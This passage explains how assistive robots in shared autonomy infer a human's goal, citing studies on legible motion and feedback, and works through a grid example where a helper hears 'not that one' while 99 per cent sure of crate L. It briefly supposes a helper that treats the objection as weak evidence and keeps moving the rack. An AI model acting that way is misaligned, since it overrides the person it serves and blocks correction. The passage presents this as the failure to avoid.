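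People also need to notice a wrong guess before they can correct it. In a separate experiment by Yu and colleagues, people shown the moves of AIs that weren't trained to reveal their goals identified the right goal only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that when people got feedback about the robot's inferred goal, it matched their real goal more often. The inferred goal also switched less often. The inference software was the same, so the improvement came from how people steered. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes using the robot's motion to show its guess. On the grid, a helper starting midway between the crates could walk west before going north, which would show the human that it had chosen L and leave them time to object before it reached the rack.

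The helper should stop as soon as the human objects, and update its belief afterwards. Suppose the helper gives L a probability of 0.99 and the human says "not that one". If the helper assumes that it mishears one answer in ten and treats the objection as ordinary evidence, the probability of L falls only to about 0.9, and the helper may carry on moving the rack. Stopping first causes a short pause if the helper misheard, and gives the human time to repeat the objection if it didn't.
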